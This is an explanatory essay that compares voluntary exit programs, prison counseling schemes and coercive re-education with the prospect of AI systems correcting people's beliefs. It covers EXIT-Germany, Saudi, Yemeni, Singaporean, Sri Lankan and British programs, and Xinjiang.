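# Deradicalization and re-education programs as precedents for AI belief correction

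## What are deradicalization and re-education programs, and why compare AI with them?

Deradicalization programs and re-education campaigns are organized attempts to change beliefs that some authority considers dangerous. Charities run them for neo-Nazis who want to leave their group, governments run them for imprisoned militants, and ruling parties have run them for whole classes of people whose politics or religion they distrusted. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do something similar. In experiments since 2024, short conversations with them have weakened some entrenched beliefs, and some organizations plan to hold such conversations with people drawn to extremism. If an AI can talk people out of dissenting beliefs, which of the earlier practices does that resemble? Those practices differ much more than their shared vocabulary suggests, so the terms need to be defined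 first.

### Changing conduct and changing belief

Disengagement means that a person stops taking part in violence or leaves the group, whatever he still believes. Deradicalization means that he gives up the extremist ideas that justified violence or hatred. The psychologist John Horgan, who interviewed 29 former terrorists about how they left, called disengagement a behavioral change and deradicalization a cognitive one in a talk that the Wilson Center's *Walking Away* summarizes.

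Martin McGuinness, a former chief of staff of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), disengaged from violence but kept the aim of a united Ireland, which he pursued through elections. The criminologist Andrew Silke points out in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Disengagement or Deradicalization* that McGuinness rose to one of the most senior posts in Northern Ireland's government without ever going through a deradicalization program. Silke also quotes a prisoner in a British jail who no longer thought violence was the best method but still held that "the cause is a moral cause."

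Ingo Hasselbach, a leader in Germany's neo-Nazi scene, both left the group and rejected its racism around 1993, according to DW's *Helping Youth Out of the Right-Wing Scene* (2003). His entire social world collapsed, so he later told young men who also wanted to leave that they might have to move to another city.

Many people fall between the two. Nasir Abas trained fighters for Jemaah Islamiyah, the Southeast Asian group behind the 2002 Bali bombings, and left it after his arrest in 2003. He told Tiba and Firdaus (2015), in *Former JI Operative Still ‘A Strong Defender of Islam’*, that he could not accept the killing of civilians, but he did not apologize for the deaths of soldiers, "because of the war." Abas later debated jihadist prisoners on behalf of the Indonesian police. Kirsten Schulze reports in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Indonesia’s Approach to Jihadist Deradicalization*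 that he argued against both the killing of civilians and the need for an Islamic state.

Whether Abas counts as deradicalized depends on the definition. Popp, Canna and Day (2020), in *Common Characteristics of “Successful” Deradicalization Programs of the Past*, a study for the US Joint Staff, define deradicalization as a shift in attitude away from supporting violence for political or ideological goals. Boucek, Rabasa and colleagues (2011), in *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists*, require the person to reject the extremist ideology and embrace mainstream values. The International Crisis Group's *“Deradicalisation” and Indonesian Prisons* (2007) complains that the word means different things to different people, and its own minimum, persuading extremists to abandon the use of violence, is hard to distinguish from disengagement. Under the narrow definition, a person may keep almost any politics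 or religion so long as he stops endorsing violence on its behalf. The wide definition requires someone to decide what counts as mainstream, and in most of the programs described here the state decides.

A detainee may also sincerely give up the ideology and still be quite likely to return to the group. Horgan, in Radicalisation Research's *What Makes a Terrorist Stop*, recalls cases in which a man stayed in detention voluntarily because his family was waiting outside to take him back to the militants.

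There is also the problem of telling real change from a performance. Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison, in *Deradicalization in history and psychology*, borrow a classification that the psychologist Herbert Kelman published in 1961:

- Compliance: a person alters his behavior to win a reward or avoid a punishment, and the change can vanish when the reward or punishment does.
- Identification: he takes on the views of someone he admires or of a group he wants to join, and the change can fade if that person or group loses its appeal.
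- Internalization: he accepts a new way of looking at things and fits it in with the rest of what he thinks. Changes of this sort tend to last.

Program staff generally hope for internalization, but they can observe only speech and behavior, and a detainee who wants to go home has good reason to say the right things. Pretending to have changed one's beliefs to be released or left alone is called disguised compliance.

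Because beliefs are hard to inspect, most programs track conduct. Of 30 historical cases that Popp and colleagues classified, nine aimed at deradicalization, five at disengagement and sixteen at both. They observed that nearly all were disengagement programs in practice, since officials measured success by reoffending, falling membership or reduced violence. Silke agrees with this approach, because violence requires behavior and changing behavior is the more realistic goal. Boucek and colleagues reply that a militant who stops only for practical reasons may take up arms again when circumstances change. Both views could be true of different people, and neither side had good outcome data to settle the question.

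### Three kinds of program

Belief correction is the broadest term. It means a deliberate attempt by an institution to replace a belief it considers wrong, whether or not the institution is right. The Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 were right about Nazism, and their program fits the definition because, as Suedfeld and colleagues describe it, they filled the schools and public media with their own doctrines and directed rewards to people who conformed. A government that does the same to people whose beliefs are right also fits.

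It leaves out some well-known schemes. From 1982 Spain offered early release to prisoners who renounced violence, broke with their organization and acknowledged the suffering they had caused, and in 1987 Italy passed a law that gave an easier prison regime to terrorists who confessed fully and cut their ties. Writing around 2010, Silke judged these probably the two most successful prison disengagement schemes of the past 50 years. Neither was meant to change anyone's opinions, as the prisoners had made up their minds before they applied.

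Institutions that do try to change beliefs, or to help people change their own, fall roughly into three groups.

**Exit programs** help people who ask for help leaving an extremist movement. Hasselbach and the former police detective Bernd Wagner founded EXIT-Germany in Berlin in May 2000, with support from the magazine *Stern* (Wichmann and Benneckenstein, *Einmal Nazi, immer Nazi?*, 2018). Its staff help callers find new friends, work and, if necessary, a lawyer.

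**Counseling-based programs** provide mentoring, religious dialogue or psychological dialogue to detainees, released convicts or people referred as at risk. Participation can be voluntary or mandatory. *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) describes a Saudi program in which clerics discuss the Qur'an with detained militants and teach them the state-approved interpretation. The six-week course ends with an exam and a psychological evaluation, and participants who pass both move to an aftercare center.

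In **coercive re-education**, the authorities detain or punish people until they profess the approved political beliefs. From 2017, authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Detainees had to study Mandarin and the Communist Party's political doctrine, and to disown religious ideas that officials classed as extremist.

### From the 1950s to the present

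The coercive kind has the longest modern history of the three. In the early 1950s, China's new Communist government put intellectuals and prisoners through "thought reform," a routine of group criticism, self-criticism and written confession. Western Europe's later programs were milder. In the 1970s, after violence by young South Moluccans, a minority with roots in Indonesia, the Dutch government responded with a strategy for the whole community. The Spanish and Italian schemes followed in the 1980s.

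Nobody called this deradicalization at the time. Silke writes that in the 1970s and 1980s no one described IRA members as "radicalized" or proposed sending moderate Irish republicans into the prisons to persuade IRA inmates that their republicanism was too extreme. He suspects nobody believed this would work.

Exit programs came next, in Norway in 1997, Sweden in 1998 and Germany in 2000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments turned to counseling for jihadist detainees. Yemen set up a committee of religious scholars in 2002 to debate with its prisoners, Singapore began its program in 2003 and Saudi Arabia in 2004. The Danish city of Aarhus started working with young people on the far right in 2007 and later with Muslims returning from the war in Syria. In 2009, Sri Lanka began a program for detained members of the defeated Tamil Tigers. By Popp and colleagues' dates, 28 of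 their 30 cases began in 1997 or later, so most knowledge about this work is less than three decades old.

The record since then is mixed. France opened a residential deradicalization center at Pontourny in 2016, and within a year it had no residents. Also in 2016, Jigsaw, Google's think tank, was developing a way to use search advertising and YouTube videos to dissuade would-be recruits of the Islamic State, an early attempt to automate part of the work. The mass detentions in Xinjiang began in 2017. In 2024 Jemaah Islamiyah announced that it was disbanding. Sjah (2025), in *One Year After Disbandment*, interprets its leaders' statements as a conditional farewell to violence that leaves room for continued campaigning for Islamic law, which would make it a case of disengagement by a whole organization. In December 2024 EXIT-Germany was still taking in people who wanted to leave the far right.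 By then, researchers had published the first experiments in which a language model argued people out of conspiracy theories.

### How the three kinds differ

Four points separate them most clearly. The table uses one example of each kind, and other programs under the same heading vary.

| | Exit program (EXIT-Germany) | Counseling-based program (Saudi Arabia) | Coercive re-education (Xinjiang) |
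|---|---|---|---|
| How a person enters | He contacts the staff of his own free will | Already a detainee, he accepts an offer of counseling | Officials detain him |
| What happens on refusal | He gets no help; the staff have no power to punish him | He faces time in prison | He stays in detention and risks punishment |
| Who judges whether the belief has changed | He does, together with the people helping him | Clerics and psychologists; a security committee helps decide whom to release | The officials who hold him |
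| Who decided that it was wrong | He did, at least in part, before he called | The state, whose reading of Islam the clerics teach | The ruling party |

On some rows of the table, the Saudi program is closer to Xinjiang's than the word "counseling" suggests, and the kinds of program overlap in practice.

The exit program EXIT-Germany is a private initiative. Its *We Provide Ways Out Of Extremism* mentions one other nationwide project, which Germany's domestic intelligence service runs. A neo-Nazi who asks that project for help is asking the agency that monitors his movement. He enters voluntarily, but he may reasonably wonder what happens to the things he tells his adviser.

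Counseling in prison usually involves pressure. Saudi counselors tell detainees at the first meeting that they can either join the program and renounce their movement or face time in prison. Horgan and Braddock add that the state holds a participant's family financially and socially responsible if he returns to terrorism. In Yemen, prisoners who renounced violence after weeks of debate were freed and got help finding work, but Abdullah al-Faqih, a political scientist in Sana'a, doubted that anyone could tell how much their beliefs had changed. Indonesia relied more on favors than threats. The police paid school fees and flew relatives in for visits, and the International Crisis Group concluded that this economic aid changed prisoners' attitudes more than the religious arguments did. Silke says much the same of the better-regarded programs generally. Early release and help with housing and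 jobs probably account for most of the effect, and many prisoners will say they have been convinced if it gets them out.

Some coercive programs are also described as deradicalization. The Chinese government has presented its centers in Xinjiang as vocational schools, and its 2019 white paper on them lists deradicalization among the subjects taught. Popp and colleagues include "China's activities against Uighurs" in the same table as the exit programs of Norway and Sweden, though they rate it as a case with too little information to judge. Including a case in the table doesn't imply approval, but the range of cases shows how broadly the word "deradicalization" is used. Horgan, in *Fully Operational?*, calls the label misleading even for ordinary prison programs. A program's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its method is legitimate, which depends partly on whether a person can refuse.

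### Two uses of the comparison

People invoke these precedents for opposite purposes in discussing AI. Some see a language model as a patient counselor. Counseling takes a lot of skilled labor. The Yemeni scholars met five to seven militants at a time, the Saudi course needs two clerics and a social scientist for six weeks to teach at most twenty participants, and Abas could spend up to a week with newly captured members of his old group before the police had much access to them. A model is available at any hour and does not lose its temper. It can respond to a person's particular reasons for a belief, and someone who is ashamed to call a hotline might be willing to type to a model.

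Others think AI could make re-education cheap. They argue that the labor that makes counseling expensive has also limited what governments could do to dissenters, since changing the minds of millions took many thousands of instructors, guards and informers. A government with a capable model could hold a separate corrective conversation with every citizen, record each answer, and decide for itself which beliefs to call extreme.

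## How do voluntary exit programs help people abandon an ideology?

People who call an exit program have usually been doubting for a while. EXIT-Germany has published a detailed account of how it works with them after that. Nearly all of the account comes from its own staff, some of them former clients, so it is good evidence of the program's methods but weaker evidence of their effectiveness.

### One exit, from the first call

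Felix Benneckenstein spent nine years in Germany's far-right scene and performed nationalist songs under the name "Flex." He recalls in CBS News' *Ex-neo-Nazis man hotline for those who want out* that he found the neo-Nazis abhorrent at first, because his little brother has Down syndrome and he knew what had happened to disabled people under Hitler. But he liked the music, and he wanted to stop feeling guilty about Germany's past. He eventually denied the Holocaust. He ignored his doubts for years, until fellow neo-Nazis attacked a friend and he went to jail. In his last year in the scene, he says in Sonntagsblatt's *Ich will da weg*, he was hardly ever sober. He called EXIT around 2011.

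Wichmann and Benneckenstein, the former singer who now helps others leave, explain that EXIT's staff do not approach neo-Nazis at demonstrations or at home because they believe nobody can be talked into leaving. *How to use campaigns for exit work?* (Wichmann, 2022) describes a person's first contact with EXIT as the first check of their motivation. An adviser then asks the caller what he wants and gives him a brochure explaining what EXIT can and cannot do. EXIT pays no money, and contacting it does not protect anyone from prosecution.

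In return, the staff expect complete honesty. The caller must describe his years in the scene in detail, including crimes he committed or planned, and the staff check his statements against independent sources. They accept that a frightened person may hold some things back at first, as long as what he says is true.

If he passes, a caseworker takes over and starts with safety rather than politics. EXIT sorts clients into three risk groups by their role, old group and present situation, and reassigns them as new information comes in. Clients often underestimate the danger because they cannot imagine their friends turning on them. Help can include a move within Germany or abroad, a new identity or police protection, according to EXIT-Germany's *Aims*. Benneckenstein's adviser warned him against saying goodbye in person to a comrade he was still fond of. He went anyway, and told Sonntagsblatt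 that the meeting removed his last doubts about leaving.

Krause and Wagner (2023) complain in *Ausstieg aus dem Extremismus* that moving someone who is leaving the scene to another state involves several authorities, and that officials who know little about the scene, or are careless with personal data, can put people in danger. Single mothers have the most difficult exits. Racist groups treat a mother's departure as a crime against the race because she takes her children with her, and the father's custody and visiting rights can tie her to the scene for years. In December 2012, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on such a case and stressed that leavers need to be safe before they can exercise their basic rights.

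EXIT also connects clients with employers and psychologists, and helps them get far-right tattoos removed when it can. Once a client is reasonably safe, the caseworker begins a long argument with him about the ideology, which EXIT regards as the core of the job. She first finds out which strand of far-right thought he followed, how much of its theory he knows, and how open he is to counterarguments. She builds on the doubts he already has, then presses him to question beliefs he has never doubted. The aim is for him to develop his own humanistic worldview and keep questioning his politics.

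Staff act only on the client's instructions throughout, except when the law requires them to report a crime. Krause and Wagner compare this role to a lawyer's. Staff can also end the relationship. Krause and Wagner count 17 of 902 cases in which either the client or EXIT broke off the process. EXIT did so when the client was not seriously trying to leave.

An exit takes two to four years on average, according to Wichmann. Krause and Wagner put the usual length at one to three years, and add that some cases take longer or become urgent again years later.

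### How many people it reaches

EXIT counted 884 cases between 2000 and April 2022, with roughly 20 to 40 new ones in a typical year. By March 2023 the total was 902. In May 2026 Sonntagsblatt reported more than 1,000, also according to EXIT, but that figure is for people it had "advised," which may be a looser category. The statistics are not always consistent. For example, women made up 13 percent of clients in the 2022 report and 20 to 30 percent in the 2023 report.

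About 12 percent of clients are 21 or younger, and around half are between their mid-twenties and 30. Most spent between five and ten years in the scene, often in militant groups. Caseworkers therefore mostly work with adults who built much of their lives around the ideology. They look after 60 to 80 clients a year, including those from earlier years.

These are small numbers for a national program, but state-run programs are smaller still. Saxony's program supported 18 people in 2025 and took in nine new cases in each of the previous two years, according to Volksstimme's *Mehr Extremisten steigen aus*. Funding is part of the difficulty. A federal ministry paid for part of EXIT's work until 2019, but EXIT's co-founder, Bernd Wagner, now says that it relies almost entirely on donations and that the lack of political support frustrates him.

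### What counts as having left

EXIT considers an exit complete only when a person has overcome the ideology that guided his earlier actions and built a lasting new life on democratic values. Quitting his party, changing his clothes and swearing off violence are not enough. In the terms introduced earlier, EXIT requires deradicalization and treats disengagement as only one part of it.

EXIT has no power over its clients, yet it asks for a larger change of belief than some programs for prisoners did. Spain's early-release scheme, for example, let prisoners think what they liked about the cause. EXIT can ask for more partly because clients who find its demands too heavy can stop calling, while prisoners whose release is at stake have a reason to pretend.

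As a police detective in East Germany, Wagner put neo-Nazis in prison, and he concluded that prosecution was indispensable but did not free anyone from the ideology. Krause and Wagner go further and say that people must overcome the ideology to give up political violence. That is too strong as a general rule, since Martin McGuinness gave up political violence but remained an Irish republican. It may hold for many of the people EXIT sees, because their ideology ranks human beings by race and so leaves little of the cause to pursue peacefully.

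EXIT's independence matters because its method requires clients to say things that could hurt them elsewhere. Wichmann describes it as independent of the police, the courts and the domestic intelligence service, and says that staff give authorities no information without explicit permission. Staff explain at the start that they must nevertheless report serious crimes and alert the security authorities to acute danger.

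It is less clear how staff can tell that a belief has really changed. In taz's *Wir stellen keinen Persilschein aus* (roughly, "We don't hand out certificates of good character"), a social worker at a state-run exit program in Lower Saxony, who goes by the cover name David A., describes some of his working rules. He accepts clients who are facing trial but starts the actual work only after the verdict, because defense lawyers want proof that their clients are reforming and he could have to testify against a client who had confided in him. He considers it a good sign if a client doesn't mind waiting or wants to get rid of a far-right tattoo. At least nine in ten of his clients have one, and he doesn't believe anyone who wants to keep SS insignia. Clients can learn to give these signs too, but having a tattoo removed takes more effort than expressing regret.

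Beate Zschäpe's case shows how contacting an exit program can become weaker evidence that someone wants to abandon an ideology when joining might also bring earlier release from prison. She is serving a life sentence for her part in ten murders by the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi cell. In 2024 her lawyer told reporters that joining an exit program could be "a positive factor" when a court set her minimum term, according to BR's *Verkürzte Haft?*. Saxony's program had already turned her down. By August 2025 another program, which the lawyer would not name, had admitted her, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *NSU-Terroristin Zschäpe in Aussteigerprogramm aufgenommen* (2025).

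Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Gericht* reports that in October 2026 the Munich court found that Zschäpe had distanced herself from Nazi ideology but still set her minimum term at 24 years. Prosecutors had asked for 25, and the court took off one year because she had admitted knowing about the planned murders. The decision is now final, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Beschluss rechtskräftig* (2026). Zschäpe may well be sincere. She applied voluntarily but had something to gain, so her application gave staff much less evidence of sincerity than Benneckenstein's call did.

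### Norway, Sweden and the intelligence service

EXIT-Germany had Scandinavian predecessors, and the Norwegian program was based on a different idea of what keeps people in far-right groups. Daugherty (2019), in *Deradicalization and Disengagement*, traces the program to February 1995, when Oslo police raided a far-right meeting place after people inside had shot at anti-racist protesters. Police arrested 78 people, and further mass arrests followed. Most of those arrested were very young, and their parents hadn't known they were involved with the far right.

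Some of the parents went to a police crime-prevention unit and formed networks to get their children out. Researchers reported that almost all of those children had left within months. But there are no exact figures, and apparently no data on children whose parents did not join the networks. The parents who organized may also have had the most influence at home.

Tore Bjørgo, a researcher on racist violence, helped turn these networks into a formal program. He argued that people often join extremist groups for reasons other than ideology and adopt the extremist views after joining. If he is right, much of a young person's ideology should weaken once they have other company, and a parent can help a good deal without winning an argument about race.

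The story of Timo Groenke, a young Berliner, fits Bjørgo's theory in part. In taz's *Damals habe ich gedacht, wir müssen zusammenhalten* he says he already held anti-immigrant opinions after classmates from immigrant families bullied him. He became a neo-Nazi in 2024, at 17, through a friend he knew from watching football. The friend's circle invited him to a demonstration in Leipzig, though at first he did not know what it was about. The police banned the group from the city, but he enjoyed the company, and on the train home the others added him to their group chat. His opinions made him receptive, and the friendships did much to draw him in.

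Bjørgo's and Wagner's accounts probably describe different kinds of people. A Norwegian boy who had been in a gang for a few months had little ideology to abandon, whereas the typical EXIT client has had years to internalize his and has often taught it to others.

Exit Sweden also worked with older people than the Norwegian program did, so it waits for them to come forward. It relies heavily on former neo-Nazis as staff and coaches. Daugherty thinks this gives the program credibility but also creates problems, and she notes that Sweden's data-protection rules make its success hard to judge. EXIT-Germany also uses former extremists, in an "Action Group" that had almost 40 members when the Associated Press visited its retreat. Some callers want to argue through the whole ideology with Benneckenstein before they decide anything. He says that calling him already takes some nerve, since "they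 are contacting a traitor."

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, has run its own program since April 2001. The services described in its *Exit programme for right-wing extremists* look much like EXIT's: a 24-hour hotline, a personal exit plan, help with debts or addiction, and a reappraisal of the participant's past and ideology. According to a document of the Bundestag, the German parliament, the BfV also helps threatened leavers find housing and in some cases contributes to the cost of moving, which EXIT does not do.

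The same document reports that before the program started, the interior minister, Otto Schily, said leavers must never serve as informers among neo-Nazis, because he feared this would discredit the program. The two programs seem to ask for similar changes of belief, so the choice between them depends largely on whom people trust.

### Why practical help matters to belief

Voluntary exit programs help people abandon an ideology through practical support, such as a new flat, a job and a therapist, as well as through conversations about the ideology itself. Giving up the ideology can mean losing family, friends and safety, and someone facing such a loss may never get as far as weighing the arguments.

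Megan Phelps-Roper was a rising figure in the Westboro Baptist Church, a fundamentalist and fiercely homophobic American congregation to which her family belonged. *Extremism and the Good Life* (2023), a philosophical essay from Cardiff University, quotes her memoir about first thinking of leaving. Leaving would mean losing everyone she had ever loved and betraying her mother. Before she could take this in, she writes, "my faculties simply shut down."

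The essay argues from this passage that reasons and evidence can change someone's mind only if he pays attention to them and follows them through. If he expects to lose his family by accepting the conclusion, he will tend to push the thought away before he has examined it. The essay supposes that most people do this at times, but extremists have more to lose than most, including relationships, a sense of who they are, and the relief of a worldview that settles who is good, who is bad and what to do. On this account, arguments can change their minds only once they are at least slightly willing to bear the loss, which is more likely if they can see another life worth having.

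If this is correct, it makes sense that EXIT addresses a client's safety before his ideology. Its staff hold that a client cannot engage thoroughly with the ideology while he feels under threat, and the threats are real. Wichmann found more than 39 far-right songs about people who leave, with titles such as "Death for Traitors." In one, the singer regrets not having his gun ready when a leaver said they could still be friends.

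The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive. It consists of one memoir, a philosopher's reading of it, and the experience of caseworkers who meet only people already willing to call. People may also profess a change of heart to get practical help. EXIT reduces this risk by refusing to pay anyone for leaving, but a new home and police protection are still valuable to someone in real trouble.

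### The message in the T-shirt

Programs that wait for people to call miss those who suppress their doubts or do not know that anyone would help them. EXIT tries to reach them with flyers, podcasts and public talks by former extremists. In 2011 it also tried a more covert approach with the advertising agency Grabarz & Partner.

The target was "Rock for Germany," a festival held by the far-right National Democratic Party in Gera. According to Wichmann, after a long planning and testing phase, EXIT's staff emailed the organizer under an invented far-right biography, posing as a supporter who wanted to give something to the cause without going public. The organizer was interested, but they turned down his suggestions to meet. When he stopped replying, they contacted his superior, who gave them the address of a local far-right shop. They sent two boxes of shirts there from another state, with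 ordinary shirts on top in case anyone washed one.

On August 6 the festival's organizers handed out 250 free shirts printed with a skull and the words "Hardcore Rebels." The first wash removed the design and revealed another message, "What your T-shirt can do, you also can do," above an offer from EXIT to help people leave right-wing extremism. EXIT staff followed the reactions through an old fake profile in a neo-Nazi forum. Within two days festivalgoers were complaining online, journalists were calling, and EXIT had put out a press release.

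Wichmann concedes that the shirts had no immediate effect at the festival, but reports that, by EXIT's own count, the number of people asking it for help to leave tripled afterwards. EXIT had been taking on about 30 new cases a year, so even a tripling would mean a few dozen people. The press coverage, in more than 300 German newspapers, blogs and forums, probably reached many more neo-Nazis than the shirts did. Wichmann also hopes that people who later think of leaving will remember EXIT's name.

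The action was covert, although EXIT otherwise insists on openness and its caseworkers do not even use cover names with clients. EXIT deceived the organizer about who was giving him the shirts, and the young men about what they were putting on. The deception ended with the first wash, after which a wearer knew who was addressing him and could throw the shirt away. That does not settle whether the deception was acceptable. The action was a modest attempt to change beliefs, since EXIT offered no argument against the ideology and only told the wearer that he could leave.

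EXIT's staff were open about a later action, at least once it had begun. In November 2014 they announced that donors would give EXIT ten euros for every meter that neo-Nazis marched through the Bavarian town of Wunsiedel, and they lined the route with banners thanking the marchers for their generosity. Wichmann and Benneckenstein report that some of the marchers later contacted EXIT, which helped them leave the movement.

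## What happens in counseling programs run in prisons and under state supervision?

Prisoners cannot walk away from a counselor as easily as EXIT-Germany's clients can, because the government that sends the counselor also decides when prisoners go home. Some people on probation can go back to jail for failing to cooperate. Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Britain and the Danish city of Aarhus have all offered counseling to people they considered dangerous, on very different terms. They have relied on two theories about why people join violent movements, and the choice of theory affects how counselors and clients spend their time.

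### Refuting the religious case for violence

Several governments have assumed that jihadists misunderstand Islam and that a cleric with enough authority can correct them. Yemen's prison debates of 2002 are an example of this approach. Boucek and colleagues, in a study for RAND, an American research institute, base their description of the debates largely on the account of Hamoud al-Hitar, the judge who led them.

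Fourteen other sheikhs declined to take part. Some scholars had feared for their safety or worried about being called tools of the regime. When al-Hitar and three colleagues first met five detainees, the detainees made that accusation. Al-Hitar conceded that Yemen's scholars had not been doing their job properly. He then proposed that whichever side turned out to be wrong would follow the other.

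The detainees argued that Yemen was not an Islamic state. Al-Hitar gave them the constitution and the penal code and promised that the government would amend anything they could show was contrary to Islamic law, but they found nothing. They objected that President Saleh was not a caliph, and al-Hitar asked where the Qur'an required one. When they claimed that Muslims may kill infidels, he answered that the Qur'an permits killing only for a rightful reason, such as war or oppression. He added that foreigners with a Yemeni visa are under the ruler's protection.

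Al-Hitar accepted the authority of the Qur'an, which was the detainees' main premise, and disputed only the conclusions they drew from it. A man can therefore change his mind about killing without giving up his faith, which probably makes the change easier. But the argument is little use if he distrusts the person interpreting the text. The RAND researchers think a cleric can earn detainees' trust through formal training, personal devotion or his own past as a militant.

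In Yemen, the program's conclusions also suited the government on every point, and detainees had to sign a renunciation of their earlier beliefs to be released. Nasser al-Bahri, Osama bin Laden's former bodyguard, went through the program and later said it had involved no long or complex dialogue.

According to RAND researchers, even a good refutation of a participant's beliefs is unlikely to have a lasting effect if he returns to radical friends and has little chance of a new life outside his group.

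### Finding another way to matter

Arie Kruglanski, a social psychologist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues argued in a 2014 article that people join violent movements in search of significance, the sense that they matter to people whose respect they want. Humiliation or the chance to become a hero can set off this search. It leads to violence when a person also accepts a story in which violence earns respect, and finds a group that believes the story and honors people who act on it.

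Most people want to matter, but their other goals, such as safety, a family and a career, restrain them. Kruglanski and his colleagues describe extremism as an imbalance in which one goal crowds out the rest. A counselor can challenge the belief that violence earns respect, which is roughly what al-Hitar tried to do. The counselor can also help the person earn respect in another way, such as learning a trade or raising a family, until the person's other goals matter to them again.

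The two theories are compatible, but a government that accepts Kruglanski's will hire more vocational instructors and fewer clerics. It is hard to say what evidence would count against his theory, because almost any motive, from revenge to piety, can be interpreted as a search for significance.

### Saudi Arabia

The RAND account of the Saudi program rests largely on interviews that Christopher Boucek conducted there in the late 2000s, so some details may have changed. Participants were detained for security offenses, and many had never been before a court. Officials released only sympathizers and helpers, such as men caught with jihadist propaganda, and barred release for anyone who had taken part in violence inside the kingdom.

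The Interior Ministry's Advisory Committee supplied the counselors, about 160 clerics and scholars and 60 psychologists, psychiatrists and social scientists. It chose clerics partly for their manner. They were supposed to talk to a detainee "like his own brother," and the committee stopped inviting some who failed to hold a real conversation. If a cleric and a detainee did not get along, another cleric took over.

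The Interior Ministry ran the program, though the counselors may not have been its employees. They began by telling detainees that they did not work for the ministry. Many detainees at first thought the counseling was another form of interrogation, and some refused to shake hands.

At the first meeting, the cleric asked the detainee what he had done and why, and mostly listened. In later sessions, the cleric tried to show the detainee that recruiters had deceived him. The six-week course covered the legal rules for jihad and *takfir*, the practice of declaring other Muslims unbelievers, along with psychological topics such as self-esteem. Anyone who failed the final exam had to repeat the course.

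Official Saudi doctrine overlaps with the militants' beliefs. The RAND researchers point out that Saudi clerics condemned violence within the kingdom but might still consider it legitimate in Iraq or Afghanistan, or against Shi'ites. A detainee could therefore learn everything he was taught and still approve of attacks abroad.

The committee's own research suggested that most participants had lacked a proper religious education as children, and officials concluded that this had left them open to propaganda. But in a study of 639 participants, a quarter had criminal records, about half of these for drug offenses. In another study, of 60 men involved in violence inside the kingdom, over a third came from homes with family problems and at least a tenth did not practice Islam. Without similar figures for other young Saudis, it is hard to know which of these factors were causes, but for some of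 those studied, the main problem was probably not theology.

The Saudi program combined theology with practical support. While a breadwinner was in detention, the committee paid his family a replacement salary and looked after schooling and health care, partly because militants had been supporting some detainees' families. Men who satisfied the staff got help finding work, and could also receive a stipend, a car and housing. The government paid for weddings and dowries because it believed a husband and father is less likely to get into trouble. By October 2007, 31 of 60 men returned from Guantanamo had married with its help.

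Completing the course did not guarantee release. Officials had no objective test of a man's sincerity and relied on the impressions of the clerics and psychologists. If they doubted him, they postponed his release indefinitely. The ministry could even hold a man past the end of his sentence if it believed he was planning violence.

Officials have also sent a peaceful critic to the center. Alkarama, a human rights group, says the center houses prisoners convicted of terrorism who are near the end of their sentences. But in November 2015, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders, officials moved Mohammed al-Bajadi there by administrative order. He had helped found a civil rights association that the government later banned. Officials reportedly asked him to pledge to stop his activism before they released him in April 2016. In October 2025, a Saudi court sentenced him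 to a further 25 years in prison, according to the rights group ALQST (2025).

### Singapore

Singapore uses a similar method, often on much younger people. The government can detain suspects without trial under its Internal Security Act, and volunteer Islamic scholars from the Religious Rehabilitation Group counsel those detained. A detainee who makes good progress may go home under a Restriction Order. "Daniel," a young man released on such an order in January 2022, went on to his chosen course of study, according to the Internal Security Department's *Update on terrorism-related case under Internal Security Act* (2022).

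People under a Restriction Order need approval from the director of the Internal Security Department to move house, change jobs, travel abroad, use the internet or make public statements, according to the department's *Updates on Terrorism-Related Cases Under the Internal Security Act* (2021). Officials can also make counseling a condition of release, as they did for a 17-year-old described in Coconuts' *Released 17yo self-radicalised teen had started preparing for ISIS, says MHA*.

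In November 2025 Singapore's Internal Security Department put a 14-year-old under a Restriction Order without detaining him first. According to *Issuance of Restriction Order under the Internal Security Act against Singaporean youth* (2026), he had started watching Islamic State videos at 12 and hoped to die as a martyr. Religious instruction may suit a boy like him, who got his ideas online, better than a veteran fighter.

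### Sri Lanka

The Tamil Tigers were fighting for a separate Tamil state, not for a religion, so clerics would have been of little use in rehabilitating them. When the Sri Lankan army defeated them in May 2009, the government took in roughly 12,000 people it identified as former members. Some had surrendered, and soldiers had picked out others among civilians fleeing the war. Officials held the people they considered most dangerous for investigation and possible prosecution, and sent most of the rest to rehabilitation centers under a bureau headed by an army officer.

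The staff, who included soldiers, teachers and psychologists, spent little time debating Tamil nationalism. Detainees learned trades and languages, played sports, and took part in art and religious activities, and their families could visit. In June 2010 officials staged a group wedding for about fifty couples. Nearly 600 former child soldiers went through a separate program built around schooling.

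Most people went home within one or two years, some with help finding work. Kruglanski and his colleagues saw the program as an example of their theory, because a former fighter with a trade has another way to gain respect. One co-author, the clinical psychologist Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, had worked with the program.

The government called the participants beneficiaries and presented the centers as a humane alternative to prosecuting thousands of people, many of whom the Tigers had forced to fight. In 2010, the International Commission of Jurists argued that the government was holding people without charge, trial or proper access to lawyers, and suggested that this might be the largest mass administrative detention in the world. Human Rights Watch complained the same year that the Red Cross could not visit the detainees. In 2015, UN investigators reported torture and sexual violence in the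 wider detention system that included the centers, and considered the rehabilitation itself arbitrary detention.

The government denied systematic abuse. But nobody disputes that most participants had not been convicted when they entered and were not free to leave. Refusing meant staying in custody and risking prosecution, so their participation is poor evidence that they wanted the program. In 2021 the government issued regulations that would have let it detain people it suspected of religious extremism for up to two years without trial to "deradicalize" them. The Supreme Court suspended the regulations.

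### Britain's two programs

Prisons in England and Wales have offered the Healthy Identity Intervention since the early 2010s. Specially trained psychologists and probation officers deliver the voluntary program one-to-one, in prison or after release. Anyone convicted of a terrorism or terrorism-connected offense is eligible, but staff recommend it only if they think personal needs, such as a wish for status or belonging, contributed to the offense and the sessions could address those needs.

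*The Healthy Identity Intervention (HII)* (Keane, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes the program as "not ideologically focused." Facilitators ask a participant what he got out of the extremist group, encourage any disappointment with it that he already feels, and help him find legitimate ways to meet the same needs. This approach is close to Kruglanski's theory. Facilitators don't teach an alternative doctrine, but they do want participants to reassess the ideas they used to justify terrorism.

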